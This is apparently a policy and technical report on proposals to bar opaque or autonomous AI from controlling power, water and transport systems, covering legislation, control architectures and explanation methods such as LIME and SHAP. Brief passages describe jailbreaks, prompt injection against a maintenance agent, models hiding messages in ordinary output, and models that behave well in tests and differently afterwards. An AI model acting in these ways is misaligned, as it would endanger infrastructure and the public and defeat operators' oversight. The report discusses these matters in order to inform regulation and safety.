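# Restricting Unexplainable and Agentic AI in Critical Infrastructure

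## The proposal, and how infrastructure is controlled today

Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water and transport, whose failure would seriously harm public health, safety or the economy. Some researchers, campaign groups and legislators want the law to keep certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) away from the controls of these systems. They object to two properties, opacity and autonomy. An AI system is opaque, or "unexplainable", if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output well enough for the purpose at hand. It is autonomous if it acts on equipment or other software without a person approving the action first. Many modern AI systems have both properties, but plenty have only one.

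### Who proposes what

*Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026 by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, gives a detailed version of the case against autonomy. It summarises a closed session at the seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, held in London on 4 December 2025. Seventy-six experts from 16 countries took part, including people from governments, universities, national AI safety institutes and the companies that build the most advanced models. They spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed to them, so the summary does not link any suggestion to a name or employer. The organisers caution that the proposed restrictions had notable support in the discussion groups, but that not all participants agreed on them.

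Participants discussed seven subjects, including autonomous control of critical infrastructure. The main restriction they discussed would deny advanced AI models direct access to, or executive control over, critical infrastructure, large-scale financial services and the computing infrastructure that hosts the models. The aim is that "AI can recommend actions but can never execute them without human intervention". A looser companion proposal would have each sector strictly limit or prohibit autonomous AI control in fields such as energy, water management and finance, where a single error could spread through a whole system. Participants also wanted to keep any model that can hide messages to people or other AI systems in ordinary-looking output out of infrastructure.

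The summary does not define "advanced". Its annex describes the unacceptable risk as autonomous control without *meaningful* human intervention, but the restriction itself omits the word "meaningful". An operator who clicks "approve" on every recommendation without reading it would satisfy the restriction as worded, but probably not the annex.

The participants' basic worry was that mistakes could be irreversible. A wrong command to a grid or a water system has physical effects, and the failure of one part can overload the next until much of the system is down. They also saw a structural weakness in giving outside suppliers' models direct access to power grids, water systems or national data centres, since these models could divert essential resources by accident or by design. Their remaining concern was jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to get a language model past its safeguards. Attackers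 can phrase these inputs in nearly endless ways, so no safeguard stops all of them, and a compromised model might steer equipment in ways its operators would not notice.

The irreversibility argument applies to any automatic controller, with or without AI. The jailbreak argument applies mainly to models that take instructions in ordinary language. It has little force against a small program that receives only pressure readings, although an attacker might still falsify the readings.

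Participants recommended that regulators require operators to monitor the "chain of thought" (the intermediate reasoning that some language models write out before answering) of every model connected to infrastructure, and to keep a software bill of materials, an inventory of a product's components. They did not propose banning systems that people cannot explain. The call to exclude opaque models comes from others, such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that experts can understand directly.

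In discussing infrastructure, participants raised only a political obstacle. Slow adoption of AI can do great economic and social harm, so governments may hesitate to bind their own utilities. Participants raised technical obstacles in other discussions. In the one on losing control over AI, they noted that nobody can yet establish the true goals of a powerful model, which might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. In the one on weapons, they observed that an inspector can hardly tell a human who reviews each machine recommendation from one who approves it without review. Both problems apply at least as much to a control room, and many participants thought that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of verification.

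The phrase "red lines" comes from an earlier campaign. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 with the backing of more than 50 organisations and 200 prominent individuals, urges governments to reach an international agreement on prohibitions by the end of 2026. It contains no rule about infrastructure. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by supporters on the OECD's AI policy site, does include one, listing "operating critical infrastructure without human oversight" among unacceptable uses. The post distinguishes unacceptable uses, which limit the people who deploy a system, from unacceptable behaviours, which developers must design out of it. The duty would therefore fall mainly on the utility. Oversight is also a weaker condition than the one discussed in London, that AI may never execute an action without human intervention.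 An operator who watches a screen and can step in (a human *on* the loop) provides some oversight, but the London condition seems to require a person to approve each action beforehand (a human *in* the loop).

California's legislature has considered a binding version. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 1011 on 10 February 2026, after the Assembly had held up his 2025 bill on AI in critical infrastructure, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reported in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*. According to the California Senate's floor analysis of *SB 1011* (2026), the bill would require the state's utility regulator to adopt standards by 2028 for how gas and electricity companies use AI. The standards would require human review and approval of any AI that is high-risk, safety-sensitive or material to operations. The regulator could also prohibit a particular model if it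 found that the model would harm safe, affordable and reliable service. An earlier California Senate analysis includes a requirement that a utility show it employs enough qualified reviewers to keep their approval from becoming a formality.

Labour unions sponsored the bill, and McNerney defended it as a way to protect jobs as well as safety. Utilities and business groups opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill defined an AI model so broadly that it probably covered outage management systems, power-plant controls and other technology that utilities have used for decades. On 28 May 2026 the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026).

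### Layers of control

The Chamber's objection has a basis in engineering. Mechanical governors regulated the speed of steam engines in the eighteenth century, and factories began to replace panels of hard-wired switches with programmable controllers around 1970. None of this equipment learned from data, and utilities now run on later versions of it.

The basic unit of infrastructure control is a loop. In a water plant, a sensor measures the pressure in a main, and a controller compares the reading with a set-point, the target value, say 4 bar. If the pressure has dropped to 3.8 bar, the controller signals an actuator, here the drive of a pump motor, to speed up, and the cycle begins again. Engineers call this closed-loop control, and nobody approves the individual adjustments. If a person must act on the output before anything happens, the system provides decision support instead.

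A utility has thousands of such loops, with layers of supervision above them. Engineers commonly describe this arrangement with the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. Levels 0 to 3 are operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of AI use at each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies come from seven countries.

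| Purdue level | What operates there | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors and other actuators | Supply data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers and remote terminal units, which run individual processes | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing load and maintaining a known safe state |
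| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens, and the systems that gather readings from a process and send commands to it | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and "historians", databases of past readings | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and agents for office workflows; analysis of OT and IT data for threats and anomalies |

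The table lists both established and potential uses, so it does not show what utilities have installed. Predictive models typically work in the operational levels, while language models typically work in the business levels, sometimes on data the utility has exported from its plant. At levels 2 and 3, the listed uses end in an alert or a recommendation. A model is most likely to be part of a control loop at level 1, and CISA advises operators to limit such active AI control unless a human is in the loop.

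A level indicates where software runs, but not always what it can change. For example, a program on a site-wide server that sends new set-points to the local controllers controls the pumps, even though it runs at a higher level.

The agencies' terminology supports part of the Chamber's complaint. Their category of AI that does not use machine learning includes some safety shutdown systems and ladder logic, a programming style modeled on the wiring diagrams of old relay panels. Their advice, however, is mainly about machine learning, language models and agents. A statute that used the broad definition without the narrower focus would cover most of the automation in a power station.

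### The AI vocabulary

In machine learning, an algorithm derives a model's behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A neural network is a machine-learning model that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and transforms the result, and training sets the weights. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. It can then reply to requests in ordinary language.

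These categories overlap. A language model is a kind of neural network, and engineers can use reinforcement learning to train either a language model or a pump controller. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same request can produce different answers, which is unusual for industrial control equipment. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions without approval for each one. Agents now often have a language model at their core.

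The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) credits deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, with unprecedented performance in perception, language, decision making and control. The National Academies also list power grid control, gas pipeline control and water treatment among safety-critical systems. The dispute is about how, if at all, deep learning should be used in such systems.

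### Six example systems

The rest of this report tests definitions and rules against six systems. Each is a composite rather than a particular installation, and they differ in how they work, what they can change and how much harm they could do.

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line. If the current stays above a threshold for longer than a preset time, the relay opens a circuit breaker and disconnects the line. It can act within about a tenth of a second. The relay contains no machine learning. Engineers chose the threshold and the delay, and anyone with the settings sheet can work out what the relay will do. If it fails to trip, a fault can destroy equipment, endanger people nearby and force backup protection to cut off a larger area. If it trips unnecessarily, it disconnects a healthy line and shifts that line's load onto neighbouring lines.

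**The load forecaster** is a neural network that estimates tomorrow's electricity demand from past demand, weather forecasts and the calendar. It cannot change anything directly. Its estimate feeds into dispatch, the process of deciding which power stations will run and at what output, and a human dispatcher approves the schedule. Overestimating demand wastes fuel and money, while badly underestimating it can leave the grid short of reserves and, in some cases, force the operator to cut off customers. Vendors have already moved related models closer to operations. CISA notes that they increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict grid frequency.

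**The pump controller** is trained by reinforcement learning and runs in a water plant. It receives pressures, flows, tank levels and electricity prices. Every few minutes, it adjusts the pumps' set-points without human approval to maintain supply at the lowest energy cost. Conventional local controllers then hold the pumps to those set-points. Poor choices could drain a tank that firefighters depend on, burst a main with excess pressure, or let pressure fall so low that dirty groundwater seeps into the pipes. Engineers can confine the controller to an operating envelope, for example by making the local equipment reject any set-point outside 3 to 5 bar.

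A camera on the train feeds video of the track ahead to a neural network that looks for people, vehicles and fallen trees. On a line with drivers, the network sounds an alarm in the cab. On a driverless line, the same network applies the brakes, so changing only the wiring turns decision support into closed-loop control. A missed obstacle can mean a collision, and a false detection can throw standing passengers to the floor. Californian electric utilities use similar technology with less authority. AI analyses their camera images for signs of wildfire so that emergency crews get early notice. The California Senate analysis calls early results from these tools successful but gives no figures.

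**The switching assistant** is a language model that helps a grid operator write switching orders, the step-by-step instructions for opening, closing and earthing circuits before a crew starts work. It drafts each order from the work request, the network diagram and the company's rules. The operator checks the draft and issues the order; the assistant is not connected to any switch. If the operator overlooks a missing step or a wrong switch number, a crew could end up working on a live line. The nearest real case is a generative AI system for paperwork at Diablo Canyon, a Californian nuclear plant. The plant's operator and a company called Atomic Canyon have deployed it to search the plant's files and synthesise information for federal regulatory filings. According to the California Senate analysis, this is the first commercial use of generative AI at any US nuclear power facility.

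**The maintenance agent** is also built on a language model, but it carries out its own decisions. It has login credentials on a utility's office network, where it can read equipment records and messages, schedule inspections, order parts and update software on business servers. It cannot open a valve, but it can cancel the inspection that would have found a cracked one, or take down a server the control room relies on for records. An attacker might gain use of its credentials by planting instructions in a document it will process (prompt injection). How far the damage could spread depends on how well the utility has separated its office network from its OT.

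A rule against autonomy and a rule against opacity would affect these six systems differently. Under the restriction discussed in London, the load forecaster and the switching assistant could stay, because a person acts on their output. The pump controller and the driverless version of the train camera would be prohibited if such small, specialised models count as "advanced". If the law also treated fixed logic as AI, it would prohibit the relay, and no operator could replace it, because each trip would need approval within a tenth of a second. The maintenance agent executes actions all day, but it has access to critical infrastructure only if that term covers a utility's office computers. A rule against opacity would allow the relay but could prohibit any of the other five, including the two that only advise, depending on how much explanation the law demands.

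## What it means for an AI system to be unexplainable

People who call an AI system unexplainable may mean any of four things. Its owner may keep the design secret, its workings may be too complex to follow, its parts may make sense while the whole system behaves unpredictably, or an explanation may exist but suit a different audience. These problems have different remedies, so a law that treats them alike will sometimes prescribe the wrong one.

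### Four kinds of opacity

Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove, because a contract or a disclosure duty would do so without any change to the technology. If the vendor of the pump controller refuses to disclose the network's weights, training data and training reward, the vendor's own staff can examine the network but the utility's engineers cannot. Even the protective relay would be opaque to a utility whose contractor withheld the settings sheet. However, withholding details is often a first line of defence in security, as Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *IEEE P7001*, an account of a draft engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems.

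A system can be too complex to explain even when it is fully disclosed. An engineer with every weight in the pump controller could repeat its arithmetic and still not know the reason for its set-point. The philosopher Kathleen Creel observes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that such systems contain the information needed to produce the output, but not in the form of reasons that a person can understand. She separates three things someone might know about a program: which algorithm it carries out, how the code carries it out, and what happened in a particular run with particular data. An engineer could have the pump controller's code and a complete record of last night's run, and still not know the general rule by which it turns tank levels into set-points, because no programmer wrote that rule. In Creel's view, speed alone does not make a system opaque, even one as fast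 as the relay, which acts in a tenth of a second, because people can examine a fast calculation after it has finished.

Some systems are hard to understand as a whole even though each part is clear, and this can happen without any machine learning. Creel gives the example of climate models, which scientists assemble from smaller models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. They then add local software fixes that make the combination run but have no basis in theory. After years of such fixes, nobody can state the algorithm of the whole. In a water network, even when a dozen simple pressure controllers each work as designed, they can disturb one another's readings until the pressure swings back and forth. The group that drafted the P7001 standard debated whether a system counts as transparent if people can inspect every part but cannot understand the behaviour that emerges, and Winfield and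 colleagues list this among the difficulties of writing the standard. Disclosing the parts does not help people understand that behaviour, so engineers have to simulate or test the whole system.

In the remaining case, the explanation is correct but the recipient cannot use it. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of AI systems that adapt work to the worker, describes software that estimates fatigue from body sensors. SHAP, a common explanation method that credits each input with a share of the output, identified maximum heart rate and the angular velocity of a chest sensor as the main predictors. A data scientist can interpret that result, but people on a factory floor can rarely act on it. Rewriting the explanation or training its recipient would help, but replacing the model might not.

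### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Writers use several terms for whether an AI system can be understood, and they define them differently. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning and that anyone making a claim about it should specify which meaning they intend. He divided the notion into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model's output but may not reveal how the model produced it.

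Lipton's transparency has three levels:

- *Simulatability* applies to the entire model. A person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability* applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The pump controller's inputs do, but its individual weights do not.
- *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton noted that nobody could give such a guarantee for deep networks on new problems.

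Lipton wrote mainly about models that learn from labelled examples and set reinforcement learning aside, but his distinctions also apply to the pump controller. The models that Rudin recommends, usually called interpretable models, fall under transparency. Post-hoc explanations include descriptions in words, images with the influential parts highlighted, and similar past cases. Lipton warned that developers might, deliberately or not, optimise these explanations to be plausible but misleading. Researchers have measured how often the explanations are faithful, with mixed results.

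CISA and its partner agencies instead define explainability as making the reasoning behind an individual decision understandable to users, and transparency as making the development and operation of the whole system open and accessible. The P7001 draft divides the terms by audience, treating explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can use. The word "explainable" in a statute could therefore refer to a method, a scope or an audience. If the pump controller displays a correct message that it raised the pressure because a tank was low, it meets the agencies' definition for that decision, but the utility may still not know how the controller would respond to a burst main.

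The agencies link a lack of explainability to harder troubleshooting, longer recovery and lower availability for operators, and to risks to physical safety. They recommend exploring interpretable models where possible. They also note that the available tools are meant to help developers understand a model, and say it is an open question whether such tools would be adequate for OT.

### Who needs to know what

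*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) argues that an explanation that serves one role can be useless in another. In its medical example, a radiologist needs to know which features of an X-ray led to a diagnosis, other physicians need to know what the diagnosis means, and a developer needs the weights and activations. People in different roles would also need different explanations of a single event in a water plant. Suppose that at 3.10 one morning the pump controller raises the pressure set-point in a main from 4 to 4.8 bar, within its permitted range of 3 to 5, and the main bursts half an hour later.

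The control-room operator who notices the change at 3.12 has to decide whether to leave it alone. She needs to know the controller's goal (for example, filling a tank before electricity prices rise at six), whether the sensor readings behind the decision match those from nearby sensors, and how long the tank will last if she returns the pressure to 4 bar. A ranking of 40 inputs by influence would waste her time. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) makes the same point about robots at nuclear sites, where a less detailed explanation may be the right one in an emergency.

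Two AI designs for electricity grids suggest what an explanation for operators could look like. GridOptions presents evidence for and against a range of options, so the operator compares them instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) describes software that proposes the order in which to reconnect customers after an outage. For one plan on a standard test network, the operator would learn that the plan was feasible, overloaded no lines, kept voltages within limits, restored one critical load and scored highest among the candidates. This explanation justifies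 the plan by its consequences, which an operator can check without knowing how the software produced the plan.

The engineer who examines the controller the next day wants to know whether the fault lies in a sensor, the training data, the network or the reward. To find out, he needs the readings from 3.10 and a copy of the controller, so that he can change one input at a time and see which changes bring the set-point back to 4. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) reports similar tests on a learned controller for industrial air compressors. The researchers held the pressure fixed and varied the forecast demand. In the simplest configuration, the compressor's activity changed smoothly with demand and always in the expected direction. This is reassuring about the conditions they tested, but they did not test every combination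 of inputs.

The engineer also needs to see the reward used to train the controller. In the simulated water network of *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems for reinforcement learning, the pump controller must meet demand while minimising the risk of overflow. Training on those goals alone would not discourage a pressure surge that strains an old pipe. If the plant's controller was trained on a similar reward, it may have learned what its designers asked for and still cause such surges.

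Weeks later, an accident investigator has to reconstruct the sequence. P7001 sets out five levels of transparency for this purpose. The first requires a recording of the surroundings, and the second adds a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the equipment. At the third level, the log must follow an open or industry standard and include high-level decisions. The fourth adds the reasons for those decisions, and the fifth requires the designers to supply tools for visualising the log. For the pump controller, the investigator would need the readings it received, the set-points it sent, the response of the local equipment, the software version and anything the operator did. CISA adds that the log should identify the AI separately from ordinary machines and users. Such a record might show that a pressure sensor had been frozen since 2.55, without anyone having to interpret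 the network. Recording reasons is much harder, because a neural network does not produce a list of reasons as it calculates.

A regulator has to decide before any of this happens, and she cares less about one night's set-point than about what the controller could do in conditions it has not yet met. P7001 would give safety certifiers at least a technical specification and evidence of how the designers tested the system. Higher levels may require source code, the materials to repeat the tests, and details of where the training data came from. Luckcuck and colleagues propose letting an inspector put hypothetical questions to the machine. In their worked example, a rover patrols a nuclear waste store, and the inspector asks why it cannot go to a certain point. The software tests the instruction without moving the rover and reports that the point is closer to a storage drum than the rules allow.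 This works because the rover makes its main decisions using explicit logical rules and uses neural networks only for narrower jobs such as vision. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system.

The pump controller cannot set the pressure to 6 bar because the local equipment rejects anything above 5. This limit gives the regulator grounds for a licence, although it explains nothing about the network.

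### Four hard cases

Lipton held that no type of model is interpretable in itself, because any type can become too large for a person to follow. If a version of the load forecaster used a linear model with 5,000 inputs, a person who took five seconds to multiply each input by its weight and add the result would need about seven hours to reproduce a single forecast. The individual weights are visible but can mislead. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the inputs also include old age. Still, anyone can calculate exactly how much each input to a linear model contributed to a given forecast.

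A decision tree takes each case through a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, or leaf, that holds the answer. In a balanced tree with 10,000 leaves, each decision takes about 14 questions. An operator could read those in a minute, so the tree explains individual decisions well. Nobody could keep all 10,000 routes in mind, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts trees as simulatable only after limiting their depth. But a short program could list every leaf that sets a pressure above 5 bar, and a regulator might learn more from that list than from reading a simpler tree herself.

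A conventional grid optimiser contains no learned model. It chooses the output of each power station to minimise cost while keeping every line within its limits. Engineers wrote the equations and can state the goal precisely, but no operator can find the cheapest schedule, or confirm that it is the cheapest, by hand. Operators can use separate software to check that a proposed schedule respects the limits, which is usually much easier than finding the cheapest one. An optimiser that programmers have patched for decades may also have the opacity that Creel found in climate models.

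An experienced operator who shuts a pump down because it "sounds wrong" fails all three of Lipton's tests for transparency. She can offer reasons, but Lipton cautions that people may explain their decisions through a different process from the one they used to make them. A law that required every decision-maker to be transparent would exclude her. Utilities rely on her training, supervised experience and record of past decisions, and they could rely on similar evidence for a machine. The comparison is limited because a colleague can question her, and because her mistakes are not repeated simultaneously at other plants, as a software system's can be at every plant that bought it.

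### What a legal test could measure

The simplest test is the type of model. For example, a rule could permit linear models, rules and small trees, and exclude neural networks. An inspector could apply this test by reading the technical file. Without size limits, it would wrongly admit the 5,000-input model, the 10,000-leaf tree and a heavily patched optimiser. It would also wrongly exclude a neural network so small that an engineer could plot its entire behaviour as one curve. Size limits would correct some of these errors, but any particular number would be hard to defend, because the reasonable time for following a model depends on the person and the task.

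A test of measured faithfulness would allow any model whose explanations correctly identify what determined the output. A laboratory might change the inputs described as decisive and check whether the output changes as expected. But a complete printout of the network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful and useless to an operator. A faithful explanation can also accompany a bad decision, and the test would exclude a model that has forecast electricity load accurately for years if no method could explain its outputs faithfully enough to pass. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) separates whether people can understand a system from whether its outputs are reliable, and argues that regulators should put more weight on validation, meaning evidence of reliable output. The argument is conceptual and draws mostly on health care, finance and criminal justice. It leaves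 open how far anyone can establish validity in a system that keeps changing, as a water network does when pipes age and demand shifts.

Regulators could avoid the measurement by using a checklist. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) classifies explanations by, among other things, whether they cover a single output or the whole model, and whether they come from the model itself or from a surrogate, a second model that imitates it. Assessment under P7001 likewise covers only whether each feature is present. But a checklist can be very easy to satisfy. A robot with a user manual and no other transparency measure would comply with the draft standard, because level 1 for one group is enough. Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that stating only that a system complies would be misleading.

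Another approach would be to test whether operators can predict what a system will do. If they can, they understand it well enough for many purposes. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) calls this property *simulatability* and describes measuring it by giving people some inputs and asking them to reproduce the output within a reasonable margin and time. No standard protocol exists. One earlier study measured how far people's estimates fell from a linear model's output, while the 2020 survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The choice of test cases would matter more than the scoring. Operators might predict the pump controller perfectly on a hundred ordinary nights and have no idea what it would do during a fire, when demand rises sharply. The grid optimiser and perhaps the load forecaster would fail the test, because utilities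 use them for answers that people cannot work out unaided.

The legal test could instead be whether a user can correct the output. The switching assistant would pass because the operator can amend a draft before issuing it, even though language models are among the hardest systems to explain. That seems right if the operator actually checks each step. Like a rule requiring human approval, the test would wrongly exclude the relay. It would also wrongly exclude the driverless train's braking system. An opaque pump controller with an override button would formally pass, even if the operator at 3.12 could not tell that 4.8 bar was too much for that pipe.

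## What explanation methods can and cannot show

Engineers at a utility that buys an opaque model have five main ways to try to explain what it does. They can fit a simple model around one output, estimate how much each input contributed to that output, search for a small change to the inputs that would have altered it, or study the signals inside the network. With a language model, they can also read the reasoning it writes before it answers. An unfaithful explanation, one that misreports what determined the output, can be worse than none because it leads people to fix the wrong thing. Much of the evidence on faithfulness comes from loan applications, court records, news articles and photographs, so it applies only indirectly to OT.

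### Scoring the inputs

The most widely used methods give each input a score for its part in a single output. Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any model that an engineer can run, without access to its internals. Suppose the load forecaster predicts unusually high demand for tomorrow and the dispatcher wants to know why. LIME proceeds as follows:

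1. It creates many variations of tomorrow's inputs, for instance with a higher temperature or a different value for yesterday's demand.
2. It runs the forecaster on each variation and records the forecast.
3. It gives more weight to the variations that lie closer to the real inputs.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted results, with a penalty for using many inputs, and reports the coefficients as the explanation.

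The linear model is a local surrogate, valid only near one forecast. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes the procedure as finding the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how far g departs from the original model f over the variations, π weights each variation, and Ω penalises complexity.

LIME can expose mistakes that cannot be seen from a model's test accuracy. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier, built from 500 decision trees, that sorted posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy on test data. LIME removed words, put them back one by one and tracked how the classifier's probabilities changed. The results showed that the classifier relied on a quirk of that collection of posts and could not have told such documents apart in the real world.

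The scores depend partly on chance because LIME draws its variations at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The scores also depend on how far the variations are from the original input. For example, a demand forecaster's output might stay flat up to 20°C and then rise by 30 megawatts (MW) per degree as people turn on air conditioning. Tomorrow's temperature is 21°C. If the variations stay within half a degree of that, the fitted line has a slope of 30 MW per degree. If they spread evenly from 11 to 31°C and count equally, the slope is about 17. Both lines fit their own samples as well as a straight line can, but a dispatcher who expects a slightly hotter day needs the first one.

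SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, borrows a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between this output and the model's average output. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (M − s − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

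M is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and s is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that expectation when i is also known. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to express an output as a sum of credits that meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the output, an absent input must receive nothing, and an input's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present. A unique answer would suit a regulator, but the proof takes as given v(S), the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. Most models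 cannot run with inputs missing, so somebody has to decide what to put in place of an absent input.

### Two sensors, two explanations

A small example shows how much that decision affects the explanation. Two sensors measure the load on the same power line and always agree. A model outputs sensor 1's reading and does not use sensor 2. The average reading is 50 MW and both sensors now show 60 MW, so SHAP has a 10 MW difference to attribute.

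With neither reading known, the expected output is the average, 50. With sensor 1 known, or both, it is 60. The disputed case is the one in which only sensor 2 is known. The *marginal* approach fills in the missing reading of sensor 1 from the whole record, regardless of what sensor 2 shows, which gives an expected output of 50. The *conditional* approach fills it in only from past occasions on which sensor 2 showed 60. Sensor 1 showed 60 on all of them, so the expected output is 60. With two inputs, the formula reduces to an average over the two possible orders:

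| Order in which the readings become known | Sensor 1, marginal | Sensor 2, marginal | Sensor 1, conditional | Sensor 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 first | 60 − 50 = 10 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 60 − 50 = 10 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| Sensor 2 first | 60 − 50 = 10 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 60 − 50 = 10 |
| Credit (average) | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the billing meter shows that the load is 50 MW, and an engineer has to find out why the output is 10 MW too high. With credits of 10 and 0, she would start with sensor 1, but with credits of 5 and 5, she would have just as much reason to start with sensor 2. If she replaces sensor 2, the output stays at 60 MW, and she may wrongly conclude that the model is at fault. Still, the equal split reflects how the two readings move together, so it might usefully lead her to look for something the sensors share, such as a scaling factor in the database.

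If sensor 1 alone drifts to 60 while sensor 2 stays at 50, the two approaches give the same result. Both expect an output of 50 from sensor 2's reading alone, so they attribute the full difference of 10 to sensor 1. The approaches differ when the sensors agree, which is the normal condition. Utilities install duplicate instruments, and even without duplicates, pressures and flows in one network rise and fall together.

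Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, worked through a version of this example in which each input is 0 or 1. When both are 1, the conditional approach gives the unused input a credit of a quarter, and the marginal approach gives it zero. They concluded that the marginal approach is correct, since changing an input that the model does not use cannot change its output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional approach, which is hard to compute, so they approximated it by treating the inputs as independent. This approximation amounts to the marginal approach, and Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop programmers from "improving" it to match the conditional definition more closely. An engineer who sees a chart labelled SHAP therefore needs to ask which calculation produced it.

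Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between the marginal and conditional approaches depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, used each approach to rank every applicant's inputs by their contribution to the prediction, and reset up to ten inputs to the average, starting from the top. The predicted risk fell far more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. They also trained a model on an artificial drug response built from 40 of 1,000 genes, and there the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. They recommend the marginal approach for learning how a particular model works and the conditional approach for using a model to study the world.

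The engineer at the power line is closer to the first case. But *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows that when inputs are correlated, the marginal approach runs the model on combinations that appear rarely or never in the training data. In the example, it pairs a reading of 60 on sensor 2 with readings of 40 or 55 on sensor 1, which has never happened. A neural network could produce any output for these impossible combinations, and those outputs would affect the explanation of a real case. The conditional approach avoids this problem, but according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), an exact calculation for d inputs requires 2 to the power of d probability distributions. For a pump controller with 40 inputs, that is about 1.1 trillion.

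*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of inputs from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no function for which an irrelevant input has the largest Shapley value. An input is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that is enough to fix the output. The proof does not establish how often such functions occur among models that anyone would install.

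### Testing the scores

Different explanation methods often give different answers about the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens. They applied six methods, including LIME and SHAP, to models they had trained on court records, credit applications and news articles, and to a ready-made image classifier. For the news articles, they compared the eleven highest-scoring words from each pair of methods. In most comparisons, fewer than one word in ten held the same rank in both lists. The results for images were mixed. When LIME and SHAP scored large patches of a photograph, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two other methods, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

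Disagreement between explanation methods tended to be worse with more inputs and more complex models, so it could be a particular problem for a plant with hundreds of sensors. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often run into such disagreement. In 86% of responses to a follow-up study, people either resolved it by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

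Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The two splits for the sensors were both correct calculations, but of different quantities. Tests in which the right result is known in advance give stronger evidence of error. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed such a test for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network. It involves replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. This erases everything the network learned, so a map that reflects its learning should change drastically. With some popular methods, the map hardly changed, because those methods were largely tracing edges in the image. If the train camera's map outlines a person on the track, that could mean that the network detected a person, or only that the person has a clear outline.

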